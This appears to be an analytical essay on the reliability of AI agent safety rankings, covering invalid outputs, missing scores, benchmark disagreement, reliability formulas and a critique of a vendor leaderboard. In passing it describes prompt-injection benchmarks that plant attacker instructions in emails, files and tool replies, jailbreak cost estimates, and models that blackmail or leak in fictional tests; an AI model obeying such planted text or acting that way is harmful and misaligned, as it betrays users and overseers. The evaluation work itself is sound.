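The audit tested whether a company choosing a model could use one agent safety score in place of another. The researchers ran four benchmarks, using their official code, on up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 or 2025. They ran each benchmark once per model.

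| Benchmark | Test cases | Models with a usable result |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 300 | 22 |
| R-Judge | 571 | 21 |
| AgentHarm | 44 | 19 |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 5 |

Eighteen models have results on the first three benchmarks, which put them in very different orders. GPT-4.1 nano came 1st on InjecAgent but 13th on AgentHarm, while Llama 3.1 8B came 1st on AgentHarm but 17th on InjecAgent. Redrawing the test cases at random barely changed the order on any one benchmark, so small test sets don't explain these differences.

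InjecAgent's headline score leaves out invalid outputs, which were more common among weaker models, so it covers nearly all of a strong model's outputs but less than half of the weakest model's. Wang and colleagues also calculated each model's score with all invalid outputs counted as successful attacks, and again with all of them counted as safe. The next table gives the percentage of attacks each agent resisted, so higher is safer. The last two columns are calculated from the scores of all 22 models.

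| Model | Valid outputs | Score on valid outputs | If invalid = attack | If invalid = safe | Place on valid outputs | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 274 of 300 | 98.9 | 90.3 | 99.0 | 1 | 1–5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 248 of 300 | 94.0 | 77.7 | 95.0 | 2 | 1–14 |
| o3-mini | 300 of 300 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 8 | 3–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 297 of 300 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 15 | 11–17 |
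| Llama 3.1 8B | 116 of 300 | 31.9 | 12.3 | 73.7 | 20 | 10–22 |

GPT-4.1 nano scores 94.0 on valid outputs, ahead of o3-mini at 87.3, but falls to 77.7 if every invalid output counts as a successful attack. All of o3-mini's outputs were valid, so its score stays the same, but its rank is still uncertain because the other models' scores can move above or below it.

Neither extreme is likely to be exactly right. In the scaffold used for the test, an unreadable tool call probably does nothing, so counting it as safe is fair for that setup. But a company's scaffold might repair badly formatted calls, and some of GPT-4.1 nano's 52 invalid outputs could then become successful attacks. The pessimistic score is the better guide for a buyer with that kind of scaffold.

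Rules for invalid outputs can differ even within one study. The audit dropped models from R-Judge if fewer than 90% of their answers were valid, but kept Llama 3.1 8B in InjecAgent with only 38.7% valid. The R-Judge rule can also remove capable models. When the researchers later tried GPT-5, only 20.1% of its answers were valid, which may be due more to the testing software than to the model.

AgentHarm has the same problem, though less visibly, because an agent that tries a harmful task and fails gets credit for safety. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, which may be partly due to the same trouble with tool calls that it had on InjecAgent. A separate count of refusals correlated with the AgentHarm scores at 0.69, so refusals explain much of the order but not all of it. A ranker can publish the refusal rate next to the harm score to show how much of an agent's apparent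 safety came from refusing.

*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, keeps failed runs separate from the start. It hides attackers' instructions in the emails, posts, files and tool replies that an agent reads while using Android apps. A run counts as "defended" if the agent resists the attack and finishes the user's task, and as "stalled" if it resists but doesn't finish. If the agent never reaches the attacker's text, the benchmark counts the run as failed and excludes it from the attack success rate.

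The table below adds the failed runs back, first as safe and then as successful attacks. All rates are percentages, and lower is safer.

| Agent | Failed runs (of 142) | Published attack success rate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 40.4 | 25.4 | 62.7 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 36 | 44.3 | 33.1 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 47.5 | 40.1 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 49.2 | 40.8 | 57.7 |
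| Qwen3.5-397B | 18 | 51.6 | 45.1 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 66.9 | 61.3 | 69.7 |

The published order, from safest to least safe, almost exactly matches the order from most failed runs to fewest. MAI-UI-8B ranks safest, but the missing results could put it in any of the six places. The only settled result is that Gemini 3 Pro is less safe than each of the four agents in the middle of the table. Chen and colleagues warn that the two specialized phone agents, MAI-UI-8B and GUI-Owl, may look safer partly because they fail more often.

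Li and colleagues call this effect "security by incompetence." It is likely to fade as models improve, so an old score from a weak agent is a poor guide to its successor.

### How the panel changes the answer

Adding or removing a third model can change which of two models comes first if the ranking uses rank positions, common scales or column averages, but not if it averages raw unsafe rates. For example, filling Llama 4 Maverick's AgentHarm gap with the column average gives 15% with all 11 tested models and 10% without Grok.

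The panel of models has a larger effect on claims about how benchmarks relate to each other, and rankers rely on these claims when they predict missing scores. Early in the audit, Wang and colleagues had both R-Judge and AgentHarm results for seven models. The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off in which models that rarely raised false alarms on R-Judge were more willing to carry out harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

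The researchers then drew random groups of seven models from the 18. In a quarter of the draws, the correlation was at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated orders of seven models would produce a correlation that strong about as often. With 18 models, chance would produce one only 3% to 4% of the time. A ranker with seven or eight tested models therefore has almost no basis for using one safety benchmark to fill gaps in another.

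A larger panel can still depend heavily on one company. Models from the same developer share training methods, so six OpenAI models provide less independent evidence than six models from different companies. One check is to remove each developer's models in turn and repeat the calculation. For the audit's three main benchmarks, this gives the following ranges.

| Pair of benchmarks | Models | Correlation | Range with one developer left out |
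|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | +0.30 | +0.03 to +0.48 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | +0.02 | −0.22 to +0.39 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

The link between InjecAgent and AgentHarm is weak but negative in every version, so it doesn't depend on any single developer. The link between R-Judge and AgentHarm is positive in some versions and negative in others, so these models aren't enough to tell whether the two scores are related.

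Adding newer models can also change a result. Among the first 21 models, those with better knowledge scores were more likely to blackmail or leak in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). With 40 models, the correlation was −0.16. The uncertainty range for the change includes zero, so the link may not really have weakened. Even so, a ranker who had treated −0.44 as a general rule would have been relying on one set of models.

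A ranker can apply the same check to the ranking itself by deleting one developer's models, recalculating the order of the rest, and publishing the largest change in any other model's place. Large changes mean that the order of the others depends on the deleted models.

### Trying every value in two gaps

When two results are missing, the effect of one can depend on the other, so the ranker has to try combinations. Wang and colleagues did this for the strongest relationship in their audit, which was between AgentHarm and a chat test that puts 50 forbidden requests into three jailbreak templates. After adjusting for knowledge scores, models that were safer on one test were usually safer on the other, with a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models.

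Command-R and Qwen 2.5 7B had the other scores needed for this comparison but no usable AgentHarm result. The researchers couldn't tell from the records whether Command-R or the service connecting to it was at fault, so they left the cell empty instead of recording a failure as safe behavior. They then tried all 10,201 combinations of AgentHarm scores for the two models, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78, so no pair of missing scores could reverse the relationship.

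The uncertainty range was less robust. With 19 models and resampling by developer, it ran from +0.17 to +0.97. If both missing models scored 0.90, it ran from −0.22 to +0.90, which includes zero. Such scores are plausible because weak models can score high on AgentHarm by failing at the tasks, as Llama 3.1 8B did with 0.89.

A ranker can use the same kind of grid to test an order. With two gaps, a chart can show which combinations of values put each model first. Five gaps with 101 possible values each give over 10 billion combinations, but a ranker who uses plain averages only has to check the extremes. A model ranks highest when all its gaps are filled with 0% and every other model's gaps with 100%, and lowest when those values are swapped.

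### What more testing can improve

Bounds show which missing results could matter, but not whether additional money is better spent on more tasks, another scaffold or another benchmark. Hardy and colleagues studied that choice using 30,859 agent runs from HAL and the Harbor Index. Both collections measure capability, so the numbers below can't be applied directly to safety, although the method can.

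They measure the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliability of 1 means that the differences between models would persist on new tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks of the same kind. A value near 0 means that the order mostly reflects the conditions of the test. In words,

reliability = lasting differences between models ÷ (lasting differences + noise that could change the order).

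For a ranking based on b benchmarks, with t tasks each and s scaffolds, the formula is

reliability = M ÷ (M + B/b + S/s + C/(b × s) + T/(b × t) + E/(b × s × t)).

Each capital letter is a variance, which measures how much scores differ for one reason. The estimates below are the squares of the typical sizes that Hardy and colleagues found across HAL's nine benchmarks. They are on a stretched scale like the one BenchPress uses for percentages.

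| Symbol | Source of the differences | Estimate | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Some models are better everywhere | 0.61 | Nothing, because this is what the ranking tries to measure |
| B | Some models suit particular benchmarks | 0.27 | More benchmarks |
| S | Some models suit particular scaffolds | 0.13 | More scaffolds |
| C | A scaffold suits a model on one benchmark but not another | 0.30 | More benchmarks or scaffolds |
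| T | Some models suit particular tasks | 0.77 | More tasks or benchmarks |
| E | Luck and everything else | 3.29 | More runs of any kind |

The formula doesn't include the effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally, or of an unusually hard task, because neither changes the order.

E is by far the largest variance, but the formula divides it by the total number of runs, so its contribution shrinks quickly as runs are added. After 90 tasks on one benchmark with one scaffold, E adds only 0.04 to the noise, while B, S and C together still add 0.70, which more tasks can't reduce. The next table shows what the formula gives with these estimates for several ways of testing a model.

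| Benchmarks | Tasks on each | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 90 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 900 | 1 | 900 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 45 | 2 | 90 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 | 90 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 90 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 90 | 0.79 |

Using ten times as many tasks raises reliability by only 0.01, while spreading the original 90 runs over nine benchmarks raises it by 0.27. These figures are approximate because they rest on uncertain estimates. Using the full range of estimates, Hardy and colleagues project that reliability would rise from about 0.44 on one benchmark to 0.75 on nine with the same number of tasks.

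They also calculated how much each benchmark would gain from unlimited tasks of the same kind if it kept its existing two or three scaffolds. The largest gain was just under 0.10.

| Benchmark | Tasks now | Reliability now | With unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

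Online Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and the models seem to rank in very different orders under its two scaffolds. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the estimated agreement between scaffolds is 0.15 on Online Mind2Web and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The Online Mind2Web estimate is very rough, with a 95% range from almost zero to 0.58.

### Whether to add a scaffold, a benchmark or more tasks

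Another scaffold is worth testing when the ranking is about models and its readers will run them in different software. If each row is a complete product with a fixed scaffold, the differences between scaffolds are part of what readers are comparing, and a company choosing between finished agents would gain little from tests in a scaffold it will never use. On the same nine benchmarks, rankings of complete systems had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models.

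Testing models in a second scaffold probably deserves a high priority in safety rankings. GPT-4's attack success rate on InjecAgent was more than three times as high in one form as in the other. If other models change by different amounts, a ranking made with one scaffold may not hold in another. Running a few models from different parts of the ranking in both scaffolds is the cheapest way to check.

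Adding another benchmark helps when the ranking is meant to cover a range of tasks and the benchmarks measure something in common. Agent safety benchmarks may not. The four in the table by Li and colleagues agreed no more than chance would predict, so M, the tendency of some models to be safer everywhere, could be close to zero. If M is zero, the formula gives a reliability of zero however many benchmarks the ranker adds. It would then be better to rank models separately for each danger and use the formula within each ranking.

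Even when tests cover the same danger, the ranker should check that their results agree. Claude Opus 4.6 had opposite results on the two prompt injection benchmarks, so an average would not describe its performance on either one.

More tasks are worth paying for when a benchmark is small, or when the rate matters as well as the order. HAL's full set of tests cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. That may be enough to rank models by capability, but a safety test that short would miss too much, because an agent that misbehaves in 5% of cases has a 49% chance of completing 14 tasks without misbehaving.

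To help rank the models, a new test also has to give them different scores. When Hardy and colleagues removed the HAL benchmarks one at a time, reliability fell most without CORE-Bench Hard, because it distinguished models better than any other benchmark. Ten of the 12 models in the table tie at zero on InjecAgent, so testing them with harder attacks would be more useful for ranking them than running the same cases again.

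### Which gap to fill first

Which missing result is most useful to fill in depends on what the reader has to decide. Suppose the table of 12 models lacked both Claude's AgentDojo result and Llama's AgentHarm result, and the ranker could run only one test. Claude would rank first if its AgentDojo rate was below 72% and lower if it was above. Llama would rank 10th or lower whatever its AgentHarm result. A buyer looking for the safest agent therefore needs Claude's result, while a regulator looking for the least safe one needs Llama's.

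*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) turns the buyer's approach into a general method. The method quickly drops weak candidates and spends the rest of the budget on the leading models whose order is still uncertain. A safety ranker who uses it should mark the dropped models as "not attempted" on the remaining tests and give the reason. Otherwise, a reader could mistake their missing results for a lack of interest in testing a safe model. The ranker should also drop a model only when its best possible score is too poor to matter, not just because it had an early run of bad luck.

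Bounds can shorten a test. Llama 4 Maverick's missing AgentHarm run has 50 tasks, and the model would rank last with 17 or more unsafe results. If it reached 17 after 30 tasks, its final unsafe rate would be between 34% and 74%, and the other 20 tasks could not change its place in this table. Rate limits stopped the run from finishing, but a partial run like that would have been enough to rank the model.

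## Publishing a ranking and reading one

Headlines and sales pages usually repeat only an agent's rank. Publishers therefore have to put the evidence about gaps in the results next to the rank, because few readers will look for it in an appendix.

### What to publish next to a rank

Birch ranked first in the invented table of four models, with an average of 10, although its injection result was missing. The table below shows a fuller entry for Birch, with made-up details.

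| What to publish | Birch's entry | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Range of places the gaps allow | 1st to 4th of 4 | Treating first place as settled |
| Coverage | 2 of 3 benchmarks | Assuming all four models took the same tests |
| Status of each empty cell | Injection: withheld. The developer declined to release the result on September 14, 2026 | Assuming that nobody ran the test |
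| Version and test date | Snapshot of June 1, tested September 2, 2026, in the benchmark's own scaffold | Applying the score to a later version |
| Cases and runs | 50 cases per benchmark, one run each | Relying on a lead of 2 points |
| Who paid | The evaluator, using free credits from the developer | Overlooking the evaluator's reliance on the developer |
| What the developer could veto | Confidential details only. It removed nothing | Assuming the evaluator could publish everything |

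Birch ranks first if the rate missing from its results is below 19% and last if that rate is above 25%. If the ranking included those two thresholds, a buyer would know which result to ask the developer for.

A full row needs these details too. Only the version and test date would reveal Cedar's problem. Dogwood's entry would also need the number of variants its developer tried, or a note that the developer didn't answer.

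The range and the coverage belong in the main table, and the rest can go on a linked page. Stanford AIMS Lab does something similar for AgentDojo. Its page shows 29 agents against 1,081 test items, reports that 74% of the cells hold a result, and marks unobserved cells differently from right and wrong answers.

### When a higher rank means a better agent

Even with all this information, a reader still has to decide whether the agent in third place is really better than the one in fourth. Huang's September 2026 paper, the source of the "unsupported" and "underpowered" labels mentioned earlier, gives a full procedure for any two agents:

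1. State what the comparison covers: the complete agents (including scaffold, tools and budget), the mix of tasks, who judges the runs, and the smallest difference that matters. Huang uses 2 percentage points when there is no better figure.
2. Check that both agents have results for every kind of task in that mix. If not, the comparison is "unsupported". The ranker can leave out the missing kind of task, but then has to say that the ranking covers less.
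3. Calculate both scores for the stated mix, with an uncertainty range for the difference.
4. If experts and an automatic judge both graded the runs, check whether they pick the same winner. If they don't, the comparison is "verifier-sensitive".
5. If the range includes zero, or the difference is smaller than the margin, the comparison is "underpowered".
6. Compare the result with the one for the original mix of tasks. If the order reverses, or the difference clearly moves by more than the margin, the comparison is "target-sensitive".
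7. If none of these problems applies, the comparison is "stable".

A pair can have several problems, but its label gives only the first. In simulations where Huang knew the right label, the procedure chose it in 96% to 100% of runs.

The mix of tasks can change how agents rank. Suppose one agent has an unsafe rate of 10% on 90 email cases and 50% on 10 browser cases, while another has 20% on both. Over all 100 cases, the first agent looks safer, at 14% against 20%. If email and browsing count equally, the first agent's rate is 30% and it looks less safe. A company that will use the agent mainly for browsing needs a different ranking from one that will use it for email.

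Huang found a similar reversal on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. An entry using Claude Opus 4.5 solved 79.2% of the tasks, and one using Doubao-Seed-Code solved 78.8%. The tasks come from 12 software projects, some with many more tasks than others. When each project counted equally, the scores became 76.8% and 78.0%. Neither order is reliable, because the uncertainty range for each reweighted score is about 15 points wide. The order of most pairs among the top ten entries is also unreliable.

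AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 recorded runs by four web agents, with grades from experts. The Llama agent has no runs on one of the four groups of tasks, so Huang could compare all four agents only on the other three. Of the six comparisons between pairs of agents, four were stable and two were underpowered.

The choice of judge also changed which model ranked first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first when experts graded the runs, and GPT-4o came first when GPT-4o-mini graded them. OpenAI made both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, but one case isn't enough to show that the judge was biased. Overall, GPT-4o-mini overestimated success by 7.9 points, and a separate automatic checker underestimated it by 8.6. Safety benchmarks that use a language model as judge could have the same problem, so a publisher should have people grade a sample of the runs.

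On tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark, 34 of the 44 submissions had results for retail but only 18 for banking. Huang compared four agents on the three areas they had in common, and all six pairwise comparisons were underpowered. How evaluators ran the test mattered much more. Counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 18 to 20 points. One model, o4-mini, scored anywhere from 42% to 99% on the telecom tasks, depending on which of four modes the evaluator used. A buyer willing to give up just over 5 points of success rate to save a dollar per task would choose o4-mini over the leader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

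A ranking can also look more certain because its publisher released less data. On the Open Agent leaderboard, all 66 pairs among the top 12 were stable, but the leaderboard publishes only averages, so Huang couldn't measure the uncertainty from individual tasks.

### Ties, partial orders and unranked models

A publisher should give an agent a single rank only if neither gaps in the results nor chance could plausibly change it. Otherwise, the publisher can report a tie, give a partial order or leave the agent unranked.

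A tie is right when the evidence shows that two agents are about equally safe. Suppose the publisher has decided that differences under 5 points don't matter. If the measured difference is 1 point and its range runs from −2 to 4, the agents tie. If the range runs from −15 to 17, the test was too small to show whether they are about equally safe, and "not separated" would be a better label. Huang's "underpowered" label covers both situations. If both counted as ties, a developer could tie with the leader by allowing only a very small test.

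Showing ties discourages buyers from paying for a difference that may be only luck. But ties don't always form neat groups. With a 5-point margin, an agent at 10% ties with one at 14%, which ties with one at 18%, but the first is clearly safer than the third.

Two agents can also tie because the test wasn't hard enough to separate them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable way past a model's safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit because no attack worked reliably on either model, so one may still be much harder to break than the other. FAR.AI also cautions that its leaderboard doesn't prove a model is safe.

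A partial order lists only the comparisons that hold. It is the best choice when some pairs are settled and others aren't. In the table of 12 models, Llama 4 Maverick comes after nine others whatever its missing result is, but it could come before or after Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. A partial order is harder to read, though, and a web page can't sort by it. Printing each agent's range of places, such as "10th to 12th" for Llama 4 Maverick, is a reasonable compromise.

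A publisher should give an agent no rank when it has no result for one of the dangers the ranking claims to cover, or when its range of possible places spans more than about half the table. The cutoff of half is a convention, and the publisher should set it before seeing any scores. This rule keeps an untested agent from coming first, but it lets the developer of a bad agent avoid last place. If a developer has refused a request that every developer received, or is withholding a result, the publisher can give its agent the worst place in that agent's range. Agents that nobody tried to test can stay in the table, marked "not tested".

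If the benchmarks hardly agree with each other, as in the comparison by Li and colleagues, the publisher should leave out the overall ranking and rank the agents separately for each danger.

### Readers who want one number

The main objection to all this is that readers want one number and will calculate their own if the publisher doesn't supply it. I think this is largely correct. Li and colleagues declined to combine their four benchmarks, but anyone can average the published rates in a few minutes. If the table is incomplete, they will probably average whatever results exist, which is how Birch came first.

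The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, publishes a Risk Index on its dashboard. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index averages six tests of risky behavior on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. CAIS runs the tests itself, which avoids many of the problems with scores from different sources, but the average still depends on how much weight each test gets.

Reuel and colleagues left grades out of Evaluation Cards, their system for reporting test results, because they worried that people would take a high score for documentation as a sign that the testing itself was rigorous. But the policy staff they interviewed all wanted clear takeaways, so the default view uses plain sentences, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

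A publisher who gives each agent a single number could use the worst rank that the missing results allow. In the invented table, this rank would be 2nd for Cedar, 3rd for Dogwood, and 4th for both Alder and Birch. Birch would no longer gain from its missing result, and its developer would have a reason to release that result. But this method corrects only for missing results, so Cedar still leads because of its outdated score, and Alder, which is really the safest, still shares last place. The method is also unfair to agents that nobody tried to test, so those should have a label instead of a number.

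### What current records leave out

Few publishers could fill in an entry like Birch's today, because most published results lack the basic details. Batzner and colleagues measured how often records in Every Eval Ever, the public store of results described earlier, include each detail. Their figures are averages over 31 reporting formats, weighted equally.

| Detail | Share of records that include it |
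|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark data | 96% |
| Standard name for the measure | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Platform that served the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of the answer | 23% |

The store also requires each record's creation date but not the date of the test. A record created this month could therefore hold a score for a model that its provider changed a year ago.

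Evaluation Cards combines this store with descriptions of the benchmarks and the models. For each result, it shows whether the basic settings are known, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other sources disagree. In June 2026 it held 5,079 results on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, covering 401 models. Of these results, 4,975 (98%) lacked the temperature, the maximum answer length or both. One organization reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the scores may be for different models.

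Agent results are worse documented. Evaluation Cards also checks for the plan the agent followed and the limits on its run, and every agent result in the collection lacked both. A result that reports all these settings might still be hard to repeat, because the check doesn't cover the random seed or the hardware. A missing temperature will become a weaker warning sign, because some providers no longer let evaluators set one.

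Neither Every Eval Ever nor Evaluation Cards has a proper way to record a test that a provider refused or that nobody ran. Every record in Every Eval Ever must contain a result with a score. The optional records for individual test cases have an error field for problems such as refusals and timeouts, but that field describes one case within a run. If a company denies access to its model, there is no run to attach the error to. Evaluation Cards takes its results from the same store, so it has the same gap. It has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, which could mark outdated results, but nobody had filled it in for any benchmark.

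Missing scores can also make a model look safer. Every Eval Ever includes a program that converts logs from lm-eval-harness, a widely used testing tool. When a test case has no numeric score, the program records a 0 and marks the answer as incorrect. This counts against the model on a capability test, but on a test where lower scores are safer, anyone who averages the scores would count the unscored case as safe behavior.

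A form with a fixed place for safety results at least shows when they are missing. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from Evaluation Cards, proposes a short summary for each model. Its example for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, has "N.A" in every safety cell. But the same "N.A" also appears where the developer used a different prompting method, and the card gives no reason for either. All three systems could solve this by allowing records that have a status, a date and a reason but no score. Until they do, a publisher has to keep a separate coverage table.

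### Checking a live leaderboard

A reader can learn a lot about a ranking from six checks:

1. Find out what the score measures and which dangers it leaves out.
2. Look for missing models, especially any that led an earlier edition.
3. Look for versions and test dates, and see whether scores ever change between editions.
4. Compare the differences between models with the stated uncertainty, or with how much scores move between editions if there is none.
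5. Find out who ran the tests, who paid and who could block a result.
6. Put the missing models back and see what happens to the order.

F5, a company that sells security for apps and AI systems, ranks models by an Agentic Resistance Score. F5 describes the score as a measure of resistance to sustained, multi-step attacks in agentic scenarios, from 0 to 100 (higher is better). The score therefore doesn't show whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target when nobody is attacking it. The figures below come from the monthly top-ten tables in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), up to the August 6, 2026 edition.

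| Model | March | April | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Not listed | 91.90 (3rd) | 91.58 (4th) | 92.33 (1st) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.57 (3rd) | 94.57 (1st) | 94.61 (2nd) | 90.61 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.05 (1st) | Not listed | Not listed | 88.71 (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.01 (2nd) | Not listed | Not listed | 88.62 (4th) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not listed | Not listed | 98.26 (1st) | Not listed |
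| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not listed | Not listed | 94.29 (3rd) | Not listed |

Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from third to first in April, though its score didn't change, because the two models above it were no longer listed. Sonnet 5 led in July but was missing in August, with no explanation next to the table. Its score would have had to fall from 98.26 to below 83.09, the tenth-place score, for that alone to remove it.

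Models seem to disappear for reasons besides low scores. GPT-5 Mini scored 90.08 in March and was missing in April and May, when that score would have put it fifth. It returned in June with the same score. F5 Labs also publishes a table for simpler attacks, and its notes for May give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 98.15. That score would have put the model second, but the May table doesn't include it.

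A table's date also may not show when each model was tested. Haiku's score was 94.57 in all eight monthly tables from November 2025 to June 2026. Repeated tests would be very unlikely to give the same result to two decimal places, so F5 Labs probably carried the old score forward. Scores did change in July and August. The archive isn't fully reliable either, because the sister table for February is identical to the one for April.

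The tables give no versions, numbers of test cases or uncertainty ranges, although F5 Labs explains its method in a separate article. In August, every model scored within 2 points of the models ranked next to it. Haiku's score fell by 4 points between July and August, and the table doesn't show whether the cause was the model, the attacks or chance.

F5 runs the tests with its own product and sells protection against such attacks. It has a commercial reason to show that models are vulnerable, but no obvious reason to favor one developer. The tables contain no information about payments or vetoes.

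If the missing models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, had kept their July scores, both would have finished ahead of GPT-5.4 Mini in August. If both had lost 4 points, as Haiku did, Sonnet 5 would still have finished first.

The next table applies these checks to two claims F5 (2026) made when promoting the leaderboards in February and to three conclusions a reader might draw from the August table.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
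|---|---|
| The leaderboards let companies "reliably measure and compare" the risks of "all popular AI models" | No. Leading models disappear from the agent table without a stated reason |
| F5 Labs updates the benchmarks every month | Only partly. It published new agent tables each month, but many scores stayed the same until July |
| GPT-5.4 Mini is the most resistant model | No. It had the highest score listed in August, but the July leader was missing |
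| GPT-5.4 Mini is more resistant than Claude Haiku 4.5 | Unresolved. The difference is 1.7 points, and the order was the reverse in July |
| GPT-5.4 Mini is more resistant than MiniMax M2.7, in tenth place | Probably, for these attacks. The difference is 9.2 points, more than twice Haiku's change in a month |

F5 Labs could do much to settle who led in August by publishing Sonnet 5's result for that month or explaining why there isn't one.
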